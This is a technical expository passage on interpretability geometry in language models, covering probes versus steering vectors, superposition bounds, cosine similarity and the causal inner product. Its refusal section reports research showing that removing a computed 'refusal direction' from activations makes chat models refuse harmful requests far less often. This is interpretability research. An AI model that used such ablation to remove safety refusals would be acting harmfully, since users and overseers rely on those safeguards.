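A probe and a displacement are both lists of numbers of the same length, and Yao and colleagues complain that researchers routinely treat them as the same kind of direction. The difference shows when the coordinates change. If every activation $h$ becomes $Ah$, a displacement $v$ has to become $Av$, because it is a difference between activations. A probe $w$ has to become $A^{-\top}w$ (the inverse of $A$, transposed, times $w$), because only then does it give the same reading as before:

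$$(A^{-\top}w)\cdot(Ah)=w\cdot h.$$

If the probe and the displacement are both (1, 1), stretching the second axis tenfold changes the displacement to (1, 10) and the probe to (1, 0.1). The two are now 79 degrees apart. Their dot product is still 2, so adding the displacement raises the probe's reading by the same amount as before.

The residual stream of a model with RMSNorm allows only rotations, reflections and a common rescaling as changes of coordinates. Rotations and reflections act on probes and displacements in the same way, so the angle between a probe and a steering vector is well defined. But if rescaling doubles all activations, displacements double and probes halve, so a probe's weights added to an activation are a quarter as large relative to it as before.

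A well-defined angle does not have to be zero, however. Suppose that feature A lies along (1, 0) and feature B along (1, 1), so that a text with amounts $a$ and $b$ of the two has the activation

$$h=a\,(1,0)+b\,(1,1)=(a+b,\;b).$$

The probe that reads A alone is (1, −1), since its product with $h$ is $a+b-b=a$. But adding (1, −1) to an activation raises A by 2 and lowers B by 1, because (1, −1) = 2 × (1, 0) − 1 × (1, 1). Adding a smaller multiple of it still lowers B by half as much as it raises A.

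| Vector | Reading when used as a probe | Change in A when added | Change in B when added |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | $a+b$ | 1 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | $a$ | 2 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | $a+2b$ | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | $b$ | −1 | 1 |

Features A and B each have one vector for reading the feature, its probe, and another for changing it, its displacement. Each probe is at right angles to the other feature's displacement, so changing one feature does not affect the reading of the other. This is the same relation as $\bar\lambda_W\cdot\bar\gamma_Z=0$ in Park and colleagues' theorem. A single direction per feature could serve both purposes only if the two displacements were at right angles to each other.

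### How far apart the two are in practice

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measured the gap in three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They began with the mean difference $\Delta\mu$, a common steering vector equal to the average activation of texts that have a property minus the average of texts that lack it. It can work poorly as a probe because activations may vary a lot along it for unrelated reasons. The standard remedy is to multiply it by the inverse of $\Sigma_W$, the covariance of the activations within each group, because this gives little weight to directions with a lot of unrelated variation.

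In the example with A and B, suppose B varies widely and is equally common with and without A. The mean difference for A is then (1, 0). The corrected probe is very nearly (1, −1), because it has to cancel B. Multiplying the corrected probe by the covariance of all the activations gives back a multiple of the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker take this relation from work on brain imaging by Stefan Haufe and others, and it is a good reason to expect probing and steering to favour different vectors.

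Researchers computed a series of vectors ranging from a corrected probe to the mean difference and tested each for both reading and steering, on truthfulness and on the sentiment of reviews. Because stronger steering increases every effect, they compared steering vectors at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. The best probes ranked a text with the property above one without it 96 to 98% of the time, compared with 60 to 89% for the mean difference. The mean difference was better at steering truthfulness, where the best probe had between 21 and 64% as much effect.

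For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a vector between the two did 27 to 56% better. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same kind of text for probing and steering, that advantage disappeared in two of the three models and shrank in the third. In 59 of 60 cases across different layers, the best vector for steering was nearer the mean difference than the best vector for probing. This is fairly strong evidence for the distinction between reading a concept and changing it at the middle layers, which the theorems do not cover. The exact percentages may not carry over to probes trained in the usual way, since Sadeghi and Becker computed theirs from a formula.

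A probe with high accuracy is therefore not necessarily a good vector to add to a model's activations. Other ways of steering with the probe may work better, such as the dual steering method in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026), which disturbed other concepts less than simple addition did.

### Features that are present but hard to read

With two features in two dimensions, each feature has an exact probe, but this stops being true when there are more features than dimensions. Suppose we add a feature C along (0, 1) to the example, and each text contains at most one of the three features, in an amount of 1. The activation still identifies the feature, because (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) are different points. But a probe for A would have to give 1 on (1, 0) and 0 on the other two. This is impossible because (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the probe would have to give 1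 + 0 = 1 there. The best available probe, (2/3, −1/3), is off by 1/3 on each of the three points.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, accordingly split the linear representation hypothesis in two. Features have a linear representation if the activation is a sum of fixed vectors $a_i$, each multiplied by the amount $z_i$ of its feature. They are linearly accessible if each also has a probe $b_i$ that recovers its amount to within some error $\varepsilon$:

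$$h=\sum_i z_i\,a_i,\qquad |b_i\cdot h-z_i|<\varepsilon.$$

They then ask how many dimensions $d$ it takes to store $m$ features if no text contains more than $k$ of them. Classical results in signal processing show that a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(m/k)$ is enough if the decoder may be nonlinear. For linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove that on the order of $k^2\log m$ dimensions are enough and that at least on the order of $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ are necessary, so little improvement is possible. Doubling $k$ therefore roughly doubles the number of dimensions that suffice for a nonlinear decoder and quadruples the number that suffice for linear probes.

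The square comes from interference between features. A probe for one feature also responds a little to each of the others, and in the worst case $k$ such errors add up, so each has to stay below about $\varepsilon/k$. Random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions typically have inner products of about $1/\sqrt d$, so $d$ has to be at least about $k^2/\varepsilon^2$. The logarithm is needed to make this hold for all pairs of features at once. For a fixed $k$, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. These are worst-case bounds with unspecified constants, so we can't use them to calculate how many features LLaMA-2 7B holds in its 4,096 dimensions.

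Garg and colleagues also show that accessibility puts few constraints on the geometry. Their construction starts with nearly orthogonal unit vectors, one for each feature and two spare ones, and uses each feature's vector as both $a_i$ and $b_i$. It then adds three times the first spare vector to every $a_i$ and three times the second to every $b_i$. The probes work almost as well as before, because the spare vectors are nearly orthogonal to everything else. But the representation vectors of any two features have a cosine of about 0.9, while each feature's own probe and representation vector have a cosine of only about 0.1. So two steering vectors can have a high cosine even when their features can be read separately. This construction requires long vectors. If all the $a_i$ and $b_i$ had lengths near one and the readings were accurate, each probe would have to lie close to its own representation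 vector, and the vectors for different features would be nearly orthogonal.

### Refusal, and what is left of "the" direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed a refusal vector $r$ for each of 13 open chat models by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones, at a layer and position they chose by testing. Adding $r$ to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Removing the direction from the activations made the models refuse harmful requests much less often.

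The removal uses the vector twice. With $\hat r$ for $r$ scaled to length one, it is

$$h' = h-\hat r\,(\hat r\cdot h).$$

The product $\hat r\cdot h$ is a reading, and subtracting that multiple of $\hat r$ is a displacement. This subtraction can go wrong if features overlap. In the earlier example, a text with B but not A has the activation (1, 1). Removing A's direction, (1, 0), leaves (0, 1), which is B minus A, so the text now has −1 of A, a feature it never had. Setting A to zero without changing B requires reading with (1, −1) and subtracting along (1, 0). The results of Arditi and colleagues suggest that their vector was good enough for both reading and subtracting, but this is specific to refusal in these models and does not hold for directions in general.

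Their vector is one of many that work. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimisation to search for vectors that increase refusals when added, reduce refusals when their direction is removed, and leave answers to harmless requests mostly unchanged after the removal. They found cones of such vectors, where a cone is the set of all sums of a few orthogonal vectors with non-negative weights. The largest had five dimensions in all the models tested, although more of the sampled vectors worked badly as the dimension grew. Even when two refusal directions were orthogonal, removing one changed how strongly later activations aligned with the other, because the layers in between are nonlinear.

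If a vector counts as working whenever it changes the target behaviour, we should expect several vectors to work. In the two-feature example, half the plane raises A, namely every vector with a positive dot product with (1, −1). Of these, only the multiples of (1, 0) leave B unchanged. Similarly, in Park and colleagues' theorem, each additional concept that has to stay fixed removes one dimension of freedom, and the displacement is unique if there are enough such concepts. For LLaMA-2 7B, that means 4,095 concepts with linearly independent directions, which is more than anyone checks.

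Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a further reason. To a first approximation, a displacement $v$ changes the model's scores by $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ holds the sensitivity of each score to each coordinate of the activation. Adding any vector that $J$ maps to zero to $v$ therefore leaves the scores unchanged. However, $J$ is different for every prompt, so a component that has no effect on one prompt may affect the next. The experiments are less convincing than the algebra. Venkatesh and Kurapath added random vectors of length one at right angles to a steering vector and saw little change in traits such as politeness. But if the steering vector is much longer than that, an addition this small would have little effect in any direction.

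A better test is to compare steering vectors from different sources. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed 11 vectors from different kinds of request that a model should decline, including harmful, incomplete and impossible ones. Cosines between the vectors were typically 0.4 to 0.6. When added to Gemma 2 9B, each vector made the model refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. Joad and colleagues conclude that all the vectors work as a single control knob. This conclusion is somewhat too strong, because such high rates leave little room for differences to appear, and in Qwen-7B-Chat the vector from incomplete requests did not change the refusal rate from its unsteered 50%.

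The vectors also produced different kinds of responses, which counting refusals does not measure. The vector from requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals stressing that it is not human, and the vector from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. The differences were even larger when Joad and colleagues removed the directions. In Qwen-7B-Chat, removing one direction turned about 1% of refusals into answers, and removing another turned 74%. In each of the three models, a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds had a larger effect than any single one, which suggests that the directions share a component.

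If "the refusal direction" means the difference between two average activations, it is a definite vector that anyone can recompute with the same model, prompts, layer and position. The refusal rate alone does not single it out. Researchers who claim more than this should report which other vectors they tried, whether they added or removed each one, and which other behaviours had to stay the same. The more behaviours must stay the same, the fewer vectors will qualify, and the stronger the case for calling one of them the direction of the concept.

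## Angles: cosine similarity and the choice of inner product

Joad and colleagues' refusal vectors had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. Whether these cosines are high depends on the cosine between unrelated vectors in the same model and on the inner product that defines the angle. The activations of unrelated texts can have a cosine close to 1. The model's predictions don't determine the inner product, because one can change the angle between two unembedding vectors without changing any prediction.

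### Why unrelated activations can have a high cosine

Suppose that every activation is the sum of a shared vector $\mu$ and an individual part of length $s$, and that the individual parts are at right angles to $\mu$ and to each other. Any two activations then have the cosine

$$\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2+s^2}.$$

If $\mu$ is three times as long as the individual parts, the cosine is 0.9, although the texts have nothing in common. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) brought wide attention to this problem by measuring three early models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. The activations of even randomly chosen words tended to have positive cosines with each other. Researchers call such a set of vectors anisotropic, meaning that it favours some directions over others.

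A single coordinate can have the same effect. Suppose a model has 4,096 coordinates, one of which is 50 in every activation while the others are 1 or −1 at random. The large coordinate contributes 2,500 to the inner product of any two activations, and the other 4,095 roughly cancel, so the cosine is about 2,500/6,595, or 0.38. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah found that trained models do have a few coordinates with extreme values.

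The usual remedy is centring, which means subtracting the average activation over a sample of texts from each activation. In both examples this removes the shared part, and the cosines fall to about zero. But centring would not help if the large coordinate were 50 in half of the texts and −50 in the other half. That coordinate's average would then be zero, and every cosine would be about 0.38 or −0.38, depending only on whether the two texts had the same sign in that coordinate.

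Centring can also distort cosines in small samples. Centred vectors add up to zero, so if $n$ of them have equal lengths, the average cosine between pairs is exactly $-1/(n-1)$. For three vectors this is −0.5, an angle of 120 degrees. Someone who centres the average activations for sport, cooking and law on their own mean could conclude that the three topics are opposites, but any three vectors with equal lengths after centring would give the same result. Subtracting an average over many other texts avoids this.

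*Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States*, a 2026 workshop study, shows how much the choice of measure matters. The ordinary distance between the activations of two prompts generally grew from layer to layer for meaningful prompts, unrelated prompts and strings of random tokens alike. This growth came mainly from the increasing length of all activations and had little to do with meaning. Differences between topics became visible with the centred cosine, which subtracts the mean and ignores length.

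### Whether predictions depend on direction or length

Cosine similarity can separate topics without being related to what the model predicts. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, therefore changed the directions and lengths of activations separately. They gave 144 prompts to three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One prompt, for example, asked which month comes two months after March. They grouped the prompts by the month the model predicted and, for each group, averaged the activations at the last position of the prompt. Adding the difference between two groups' averages to an activation moved the prediction from one group's month towards the other's, mainly in the last third of the layers.

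They then kept the length of the last activation and replaced its direction with that of another month's average. This still worked in the late layers. Changing only the length to the other month's typical length had no effect at any layer.

The length changes failed partly because of the architecture. RMSNorm removes the activation's length just before the unembedding, so rescaling the output of the last layer cannot change the prediction. Rescaling a few layers earlier matters only because it changes the relative size of what the later layers add. The success of the direction changes is more informative, since it shows that the average direction for "May" is enough to make a model answer "May". But replacing the whole direction changes thousands of coordinates at once, so the result doesn't show which part of the direction produces the answer.

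Haim and McNamee also intervened on the starting month in the prompt. Adding the difference between two months' average activations worked in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, while replacing the activation's direction failed at every layer. They conclude that angles in early layers do not control the prediction. This doesn't quite follow, because replacement could have failed by discarding information particular to the prompt. If activations for different months have similar lengths, both methods put the activation near the average for the new month, and that loss of information is the main difference between them.

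Their other test left the activations unaltered and compared the angle between each pair, for 1,000 Wikipedia passages, with a symmetric version of the KL divergence between the two predicted distributions. When the activations came from different tokens, the angle was unrelated to the divergence in early layers but correlated with it in late ones. Ordinary distance had no stable relation to the divergence at any depth. The cosine between activations is thus some guide to whether two texts lead to similar predictions, but only in late layers.

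### What training leaves undetermined

For the unembedding vectors there is a more basic problem. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied it in matrix factorisation, a method that many recommendation systems use. The system gives each user and each film a vector and predicts the user's interest from their inner product. Stretching all film vectors along one axis and shrinking all user vectors along it by the same factor leaves every prediction unchanged. Take two films with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. After stretching the first axis by a factor $a$, their cosine is

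$$\frac{a^2-1}{a^2+1},$$

which is 0.8 for $a=3$ and −0.8 for $a=1/3$. With as many dimensions as films, one permitted scaling even puts all films at right angles to each other. Whether training settles on one scaling depends on the penalty it uses to keep numbers small. A penalty on the predictions leaves the scaling open. A penalty on the user and film vectors separately does fix it, but there is no particular reason why the resulting cosines should track similarity.

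A language model's scores have the same structure, so anyone interpreting the angle between two concept directions has to choose an inner product on other grounds.

### Deriving the causal inner product

Park and colleagues choose an inner product based on which concepts can vary independently of each other. They call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and language are causally separable, but English→French and English→Russian are not, because a word cannot change from English into both French and Russian. They define a causal inner product as one that puts the directions of any two causally separable concepts at right angles.

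Every inner product has the form $\langle u,v\rangle=u^\top M v$, where $M$ is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length, so finding the right inner product means finding $M$. By the previous section's theorem, the displacement $\bar\lambda_W$ that changes concept $W$ has an inner product of zero with the word-pair direction $\bar\gamma_Z$ of every concept $Z$ that is causally separable from $W$. If $M$ defines a causal inner product, $M\bar\gamma_W$ has this property too. Given enough separable concepts, only one direction has it, so $M\bar\gamma_W$ must be the displacement. Multiplying by the right $M$ would therefore convert the word-pair direction, which is used to read a concept, into the displacement that changes it.

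To find $M$ without first listing thousands of concepts, Park and colleagues also assume that the readings $\bar\lambda_W\cdot\gamma$ and $\bar\lambda_Z\cdot\gamma$ are uncorrelated across the vocabulary when $W$ and $Z$ are causally separable. For example, learning that a randomly chosen token is French should reveal little about whether it is male or female. The assumption applies to the list of tokens and not to ordinary text, where the two readings may well be correlated.

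Now take $d$ concepts, all causally separable from each other, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Scale their directions to length one under $M$ and make them the columns of a matrix $G$. Write $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. The two requirements become

$$G^\top M G=I,\qquad G^\top M\,\Sigma\,M G=D^{-1},$$

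where $I$ is the identity matrix and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. The diagonal of $D^{-1}$ contains the variance of each concept's reading, and the zeros elsewhere express the assumption. The first equation gives $M^{-1}=GG^\top$, and substituting this into the second gives $\Sigma=GD^{-1}G^\top$. If $D$ is the identity, then $\Sigma=GG^\top=M^{-1}$, and so

$$\langle u,v\rangle_C=u^\top\Sigma^{-1}v.$$

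Four tokens are enough to see this work. Let "king" be (0, 0), "queen" (1, 0), "roi" (1, 1) and "reine" (2, 1). The gender direction is (1, 0) and the language direction is (1, 1), so the ordinary angle between them is 45 degrees. The covariance matrix of the four tokens and its inverse are

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.25\\0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-4\\-4&8\end{pmatrix}.$$

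Multiplying the gender direction by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives (4, −4), whose product with the language direction is 4 − 4 = 0. The two concepts are therefore at right angles under the new inner product. Adding a multiple of (4, −4) to a final activation raises the probability of "queen" relative to "king" without raising that of "roi" relative to "king".

The result depends on the vocabulary. If "reine" were missing, the same calculation with the three remaining tokens would give an angle of 60 degrees, even though gender and language could vary as freely as before. Real vocabularies have such gaps. LLaMA-2, for example, has no token for "princess". The calculation also gives every token equal weight, so a fragment of computer code counts as much as "the".

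Setting $D$ to the identity was a choice. A symmetric $d\times d$ matrix has $d(d+1)/2$ free entries, and requiring $d$ concepts to be at right angles fixes $d(d-1)/2$ of them, which leaves $d$ free parameters, or 4,096 for LLaMA-2 7B. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for setting these parameters. Changing them keeps the $d$ concepts at right angles but changes other angles. Suppose two separable concepts lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1). With $M$ equal to the identity, the angle between (1, 0) and a third direction, (1, 1), is 45 degrees. If $M$ counts the second axis nine times as heavily, that angle becomes 72 degrees, while the first two concepts stay at right angles. The theory therefore gives a meaning to a cosine of zero, but not to the exact size of a cosine such as 0.4.

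The choice $M=\Sigma^{-1}$ has one advantage that does not depend on any theory of concepts. A stretch of the unembedding vectors changes their covariance to match, and a shift leaves it alone, so the angle between two concept directions stays the same. An equivalent procedure is to whiten the unembedding vectors,

$$g(y)=\Sigma^{-1/2}\big(\gamma(y)-\bar\gamma\big),$$

where $\bar\gamma$ is their average, and then use ordinary angles. After whitening, the vocabulary has the same spread in every direction.

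### Right angles between 27 concepts

Park and colleagues computed the causal inner product for every pair of their 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B and plotted the absolute values as a heatmap. Most values were close to zero. The exceptions formed blocks of related concepts, such as the ten that concern verb forms and the four language pairs. Capitalisation was also related to the language pairs, except for French→Spanish. Park and colleagues attribute this to spelling rules, since French and Spanish capitalise words in similar ways while German capitalises all nouns.

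Most separable concepts in LLaMA-2 were nearly orthogonal under the ordinary inner product as well, which surprised Park and colleagues. The main exception was the contrast between common and uncommon words, which overlapped with many separable concepts under the ordinary inner product but not under the causal one. In Gemma 2B, a smaller model from Google, separable concepts were nearly orthogonal only under the causal inner product.

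The values near zero are weaker evidence than they look, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. To see how nearly, take two random directions and rotate the space so that one of them is the first axis. The cosine between them is then the first coordinate $u_1$ of the other, a unit vector. Its squared coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so

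$$\mathbb{E}[u_1]=0,\qquad \mathbb{E}[u_1^2]=\frac1d,\qquad \text{standard deviation}=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}.$$

In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016, which corresponds to less than one degree from perpendicular. Vectors that vary mainly along a few axes have larger cosines by chance, as if the space had fewer dimensions. Whitening removes this unevenness from the vocabulary vectors, so it pushes the cosines between unrelated directions towards the $1/\sqrt d$ baseline whether or not the directions represent separable concepts.

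The blocks are a more promising sign of structure, but part of them could come from shared words. "Accept" appears both in the pair "accept", "accepts" and in the pair "accept", "accepted". If every token had a random vector of the same length, the differences "accepts" − "accept" and "accepted" − "accept" would still have a cosine of 0.5, because both subtract the same vector. For two concepts with $n_1$ and $n_2$ word pairs, $m$ of which have such a word in common, random vectors give about

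$$\frac{m}{2\sqrt{n_1 n_2}}.$$

This comes to 0.49 if the 32 pairs for one verb form and the 31 for another have 31 verbs in common. By the same argument, English→French and French→German should overlap, but English→French and German→Spanish should not, which is the pattern Park and colleagues found. The natural control would be to shuffle the unembedding vectors among the tokens, keep the word lists, and compute the heatmap again. They compared against the ordinary inner product instead, so it is still unclear how far the blocks exceed chance. The link between capitalisation and German is harder to explain by shared words, and a pair such as "ami" and "Freund" does differ in capitalisation.

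Park and colleagues offer two further checks, but both measure much the same thing as the heatmap. One shows that the readings for gender and for English→French are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. With $\bar\lambda_W=\Sigma^{-1}\bar\gamma_W$, the covariance of two readings is

$$\bar\gamma_W^\top\Sigma^{-1}\,\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1}\bar\gamma_Z=\bar\gamma_W^\top\Sigma^{-1}\bar\gamma_Z,$$

which is the causal inner product itself. The other check is the steering experiment from the previous section, where adding the gender displacement did not favour "King" over "king". The change in those log-odds is the causal inner product of the gender direction with the difference between the two words, whatever the prompt. If that inner product is small because most things are nearly orthogonal after whitening, the steering result follows automatically.

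Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *When Language Representations Interact*. They studied all 28 pairs of eight Germanic and Romance languages in three newer models and found that most contrasts without a language in common were nearly orthogonal to each other. They concede that whitening in many dimensions can produce this result, so they also examined the deviations from a right angle, which they report followed linguistic similarity. This is a better test, but related languages also share spellings. A word that Spanish and Portuguese spell identically has one token and therefore one vector, which can create overlap by itself. Adding the paper's language vectors changed the log-odds of individual words in the expected direction but gave only limited control over the text that the models generated.

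### From word pairs to categories

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024), Park, Choe and colleagues extend the theory to concepts without matched word pairs, such as "animal", by representing each as the set of all tokens that belong to it. They require that adding the vector for "animal" to a final activation makes animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of different kinds of animal.

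This requirement means that all animal words must have the same inner product with the animal vector $\ell_{\text{animal}}$. If "dog" had a larger inner product with it than "cat" did, adding the vector would favour "dog" over "cat". By the same argument, all other words must share a single value, which becomes zero with a suitable choice of origin. Park and colleagues use this to give each category vector a length as well as a direction.

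A category and its subcategories then have a simple geometric relation. The vector $\ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}}$ has one inner product with all mammals, another with all other animals, and zero with everything else. Adding it only changes what kind of animal the next word is likely to be, and the animal vector is not supposed to affect that. So

$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}})=0.$$

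The vector for "mammal" is therefore the "animal" vector plus another vector at right angles to it. The vectors for "mammal" and "bird" both contain the "animal" vector, so the cosine between them should be clearly positive.

Park and colleagues tested this on 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that records which words are kinds of which, using the whitened unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B. Parent vectors were nearly orthogonal to the differences between child and parent vectors, but not when the whitening was omitted. In one steering test, adding the plant→animal vector changed the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average. It changed the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words by an average of −0.06, with a standard deviation of 1.2.

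These steering results should also be compared with chance. Whitened vectors have a variance of one in every direction, so adding a random vector of length one would change the log-odds of random word pairs by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The small off-target effect is what chance would produce. Park and colleagues measured the large on-target effect on the same words they had used to compute the vectors, so it is not conclusive either. Two random categories of 150 words each, with each category's average as its vector, would give a change of about $\sqrt{2\times2048/150}$, or 5.2.

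### Bleggs, nonsense categories and untrained models

Golechha and others made the general form of this objection in *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* and at greater length in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They ran the original code on categories that should not show the predicted structure. Some were lists of words for emotions such as joy and sadness, and others were nonsense groupings such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". In the plots, words for joy were spread around zero along the sadness vector, although they had expected negative values because joy and sadness are opposites. The nonsense categories looked just like the animal categories, and so did categories computed from an unembedding table of random numbers.

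A six-token example illustrates how this can happen. Suppose the vocabulary consists of the tokens $a$ to $f$, and whitening has put their vectors at right angles with length one, which is possible with six or more dimensions if one ignores centring. Call $a$, $b$ and $c$ "bleggs", call $a$ alone a "lant" and $b$ alone a "nant". With averages as category vectors, $\ell_{\text{blegg}}=(a+b+c)/3$, and

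$$\ell_{\text{blegg}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{lant}}-\ell_{\text{blegg}})=\tfrac13-\tfrac39=0,\qquad \ell_{\text{blegg}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{lant}}-\ell_{\text{nant}})=\tfrac13-\tfrac13=0.$$

The made-up hierarchy satisfies the theorem exactly. This calculation uses averages because they have the lengths that Park and colleagues' definition requires. Golechha and others use sums, which make the first product −2, but that does not undermine the argument. Gemma 2B has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening cannot put all of its tokens at right angles to each other. But random vectors in 2,048 dimensions have cosines of around 0.022, so made-up hierarchies still satisfy the relation approximately.

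Park and colleagues had observed that categories such as mammal, bird and fish form a simplex, which is a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent with more corners. The critics argue that finding a simplex is not evidence of anything, because any three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and five random points in 2,048 dimensions practically always form a simplex.

### What shuffled vectors do not reproduce

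Park replied to the critics, agreeing that the original experiments lacked baselines but noting that the critics' plots did not include a vector for joy. He computed one from their word lists and found a cosine of 0.22 with the sadness vector. This is about ten times the chance level of 0.022, so the two vectors are not orthogonal. They are not opposites either, but Park and colleagues' theory does not require them to be, because it holds that both contain the vector for emotion. Park also reported a cosine of 0.68 between sadness and the difference between sadness and joy, but this is uninformative, since two orthogonal vectors of equal length would give 0.71.

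The revised version of the hierarchy paper contains the missing controls. In the most important one, Park and colleagues shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, which keeps the word lists and the set of vectors the same but removes any connection between the two.

| Measurement in Gemma 2B | Trained vectors | Shuffled vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Projection of held-out words onto their category's vector (1 = full member) | Near 1 | Near 0 |
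| Cosine of parent with child − parent, using all words | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| The same cosine, with parent and child estimated from separate random samples of 70% of their words | Near 0 | Around −0.2 |
| Cosine between categories with the same parent | Clearly positive | Near 0 |

With all words included, shuffled and trained vectors both show the predicted right angle, so Golechha and others were correct that this result alone did not demonstrate semantic structure. Park and colleagues trace it to the word lists. Every mammal word is also on the animal list, which is enough to produce a right angle when the token vectors are nearly orthogonal. Another of their controls used a random category as the parent and gave cosines far from zero. This rules out only the simplest explanation for the right angle, that all category vectors are nearly orthogonal to each other, because unrelated vectors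 of equal length would give a cosine of about −0.71.

The separate samples are more informative because they break the link between the lists, since some of the words used for "mammal" are missing from the sample used for "animal". The right angle disappears for shuffled vectors but survives for trained ones, which means that the missing words have something in common with the rest. Part of the result is still arithmetic, because if the subcategories divide up all of a parent's words and every vector is an average, the subcategories' deviations from a right angle have to cancel out. The result could still have failed for individual subcategories. For instance, if mammals were more typical animals than fish, "mammal" would have a positive value and "fish" a negative one.

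The best evidence is that held-out words align with their category and that sibling categories resemble each other. Mammals and birds share no words in WordNet, so overlap cannot explain a positive cosine between them, and shuffling removes it. Related concepts therefore align more than expected by chance in this experiment, which the heatmap of 27 concepts could not establish. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) also tests prediction, inferring which WordNet concepts are kinds of others from how strongly they project onto the directions of each other's attributes. The best F1 score, which reflects both missed and false relations, was 77.1 out of 100, and the method consistently beat random baselines.

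A real geometric pattern need not be something the model has a special mechanism for. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain it by how often words appear near each other. They confirmed that words closer together in the WordNet tree co-occur more often, with the association falling by about 70% for each step in one small tree of organisms. Suppose the inner product of two word vectors is a function $f$ of the number of steps between the words. "Animal" is one step from both "bird" and "fish", and "plant" is three steps from both, so

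$$(\text{animal}-\text{plant})\cdot(\text{bird}-\text{fish})=f(1)-f(1)-f(3)+f(3)=0.$$

The right angle follows from the symmetry of the tree and does not require that one concept be adjustable without affecting another. Nava and Wyart also prove that, under their assumptions, the main axes of variation separate the broadest branches first, such as plants and animals, and finer ones later. They found this order in word2vec, a simple method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence, and in Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors. Word2vec has no layers that could use a hierarchy, so finding this geometry in a language model does not show that the model uses one.

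The causal inner product also applies only at the end of the model. Park and colleagues describe the geometry of internal layers as an open question, and Haim and McNamee suggest that different inner products may be appropriate at different depths. Park and colleagues have since turned to information geometry, which measures a change in an activation by its effect on the output probabilities.

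## Distance measured by change in the model's output

The causal inner product uses the same covariance matrix for every prompt. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park and colleagues propose a distance that instead depends on the current prediction. Two final activations are close by this measure if they lead to similar next-token probabilities. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that activations close in ordinary distance can lead to very different predictions, and distant ones to similar predictions.

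When distance is measured by change in the model's output, two activations are close if they lead to similar predictions. The final activations for a sentence about tax law and a sentence about tennis may be close because the model predicts a full stop next in both, even though the sentences have nothing else in common. But the distance has a definite meaning and does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

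### The KL divergence of a small step

The usual measure of how far one prediction is from another is the KL divergence. If $P$ is the distribution before a change and $Q$ the distribution after it,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is the average drop in log-probability, when $P$ is replaced by $Q$, for tokens drawn from $P$. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and it is not symmetric. It becomes very large if $Q$ gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under $P$, but stays moderate if $Q$ gives some probability to a token that $P$ practically rules out.

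For softmax predictions the formula simplifies. The log-probability of a token is $\lambda\cdot\gamma(y)-A(\lambda)$, where $A(\lambda)$ is the logarithm of the sum in the softmax denominator. If the final activation changes by $\Delta$, then

$$D=A(\lambda+\Delta)-A(\lambda)-\Delta\cdot\mathbb{E}[\gamma].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[\gamma]$ is the average unembedding vector, weighted by the current probabilities. It is also the slope of $A$, so the last term cancels the first-order part of the change in $A$. For a small step, the second-order part is almost all that is left:

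$$D\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta,\qquad H=\mathbb{E}\big[(\gamma-\mathbb{E}[\gamma])(\gamma-\mathbb{E}[\gamma])^\top\big].$$

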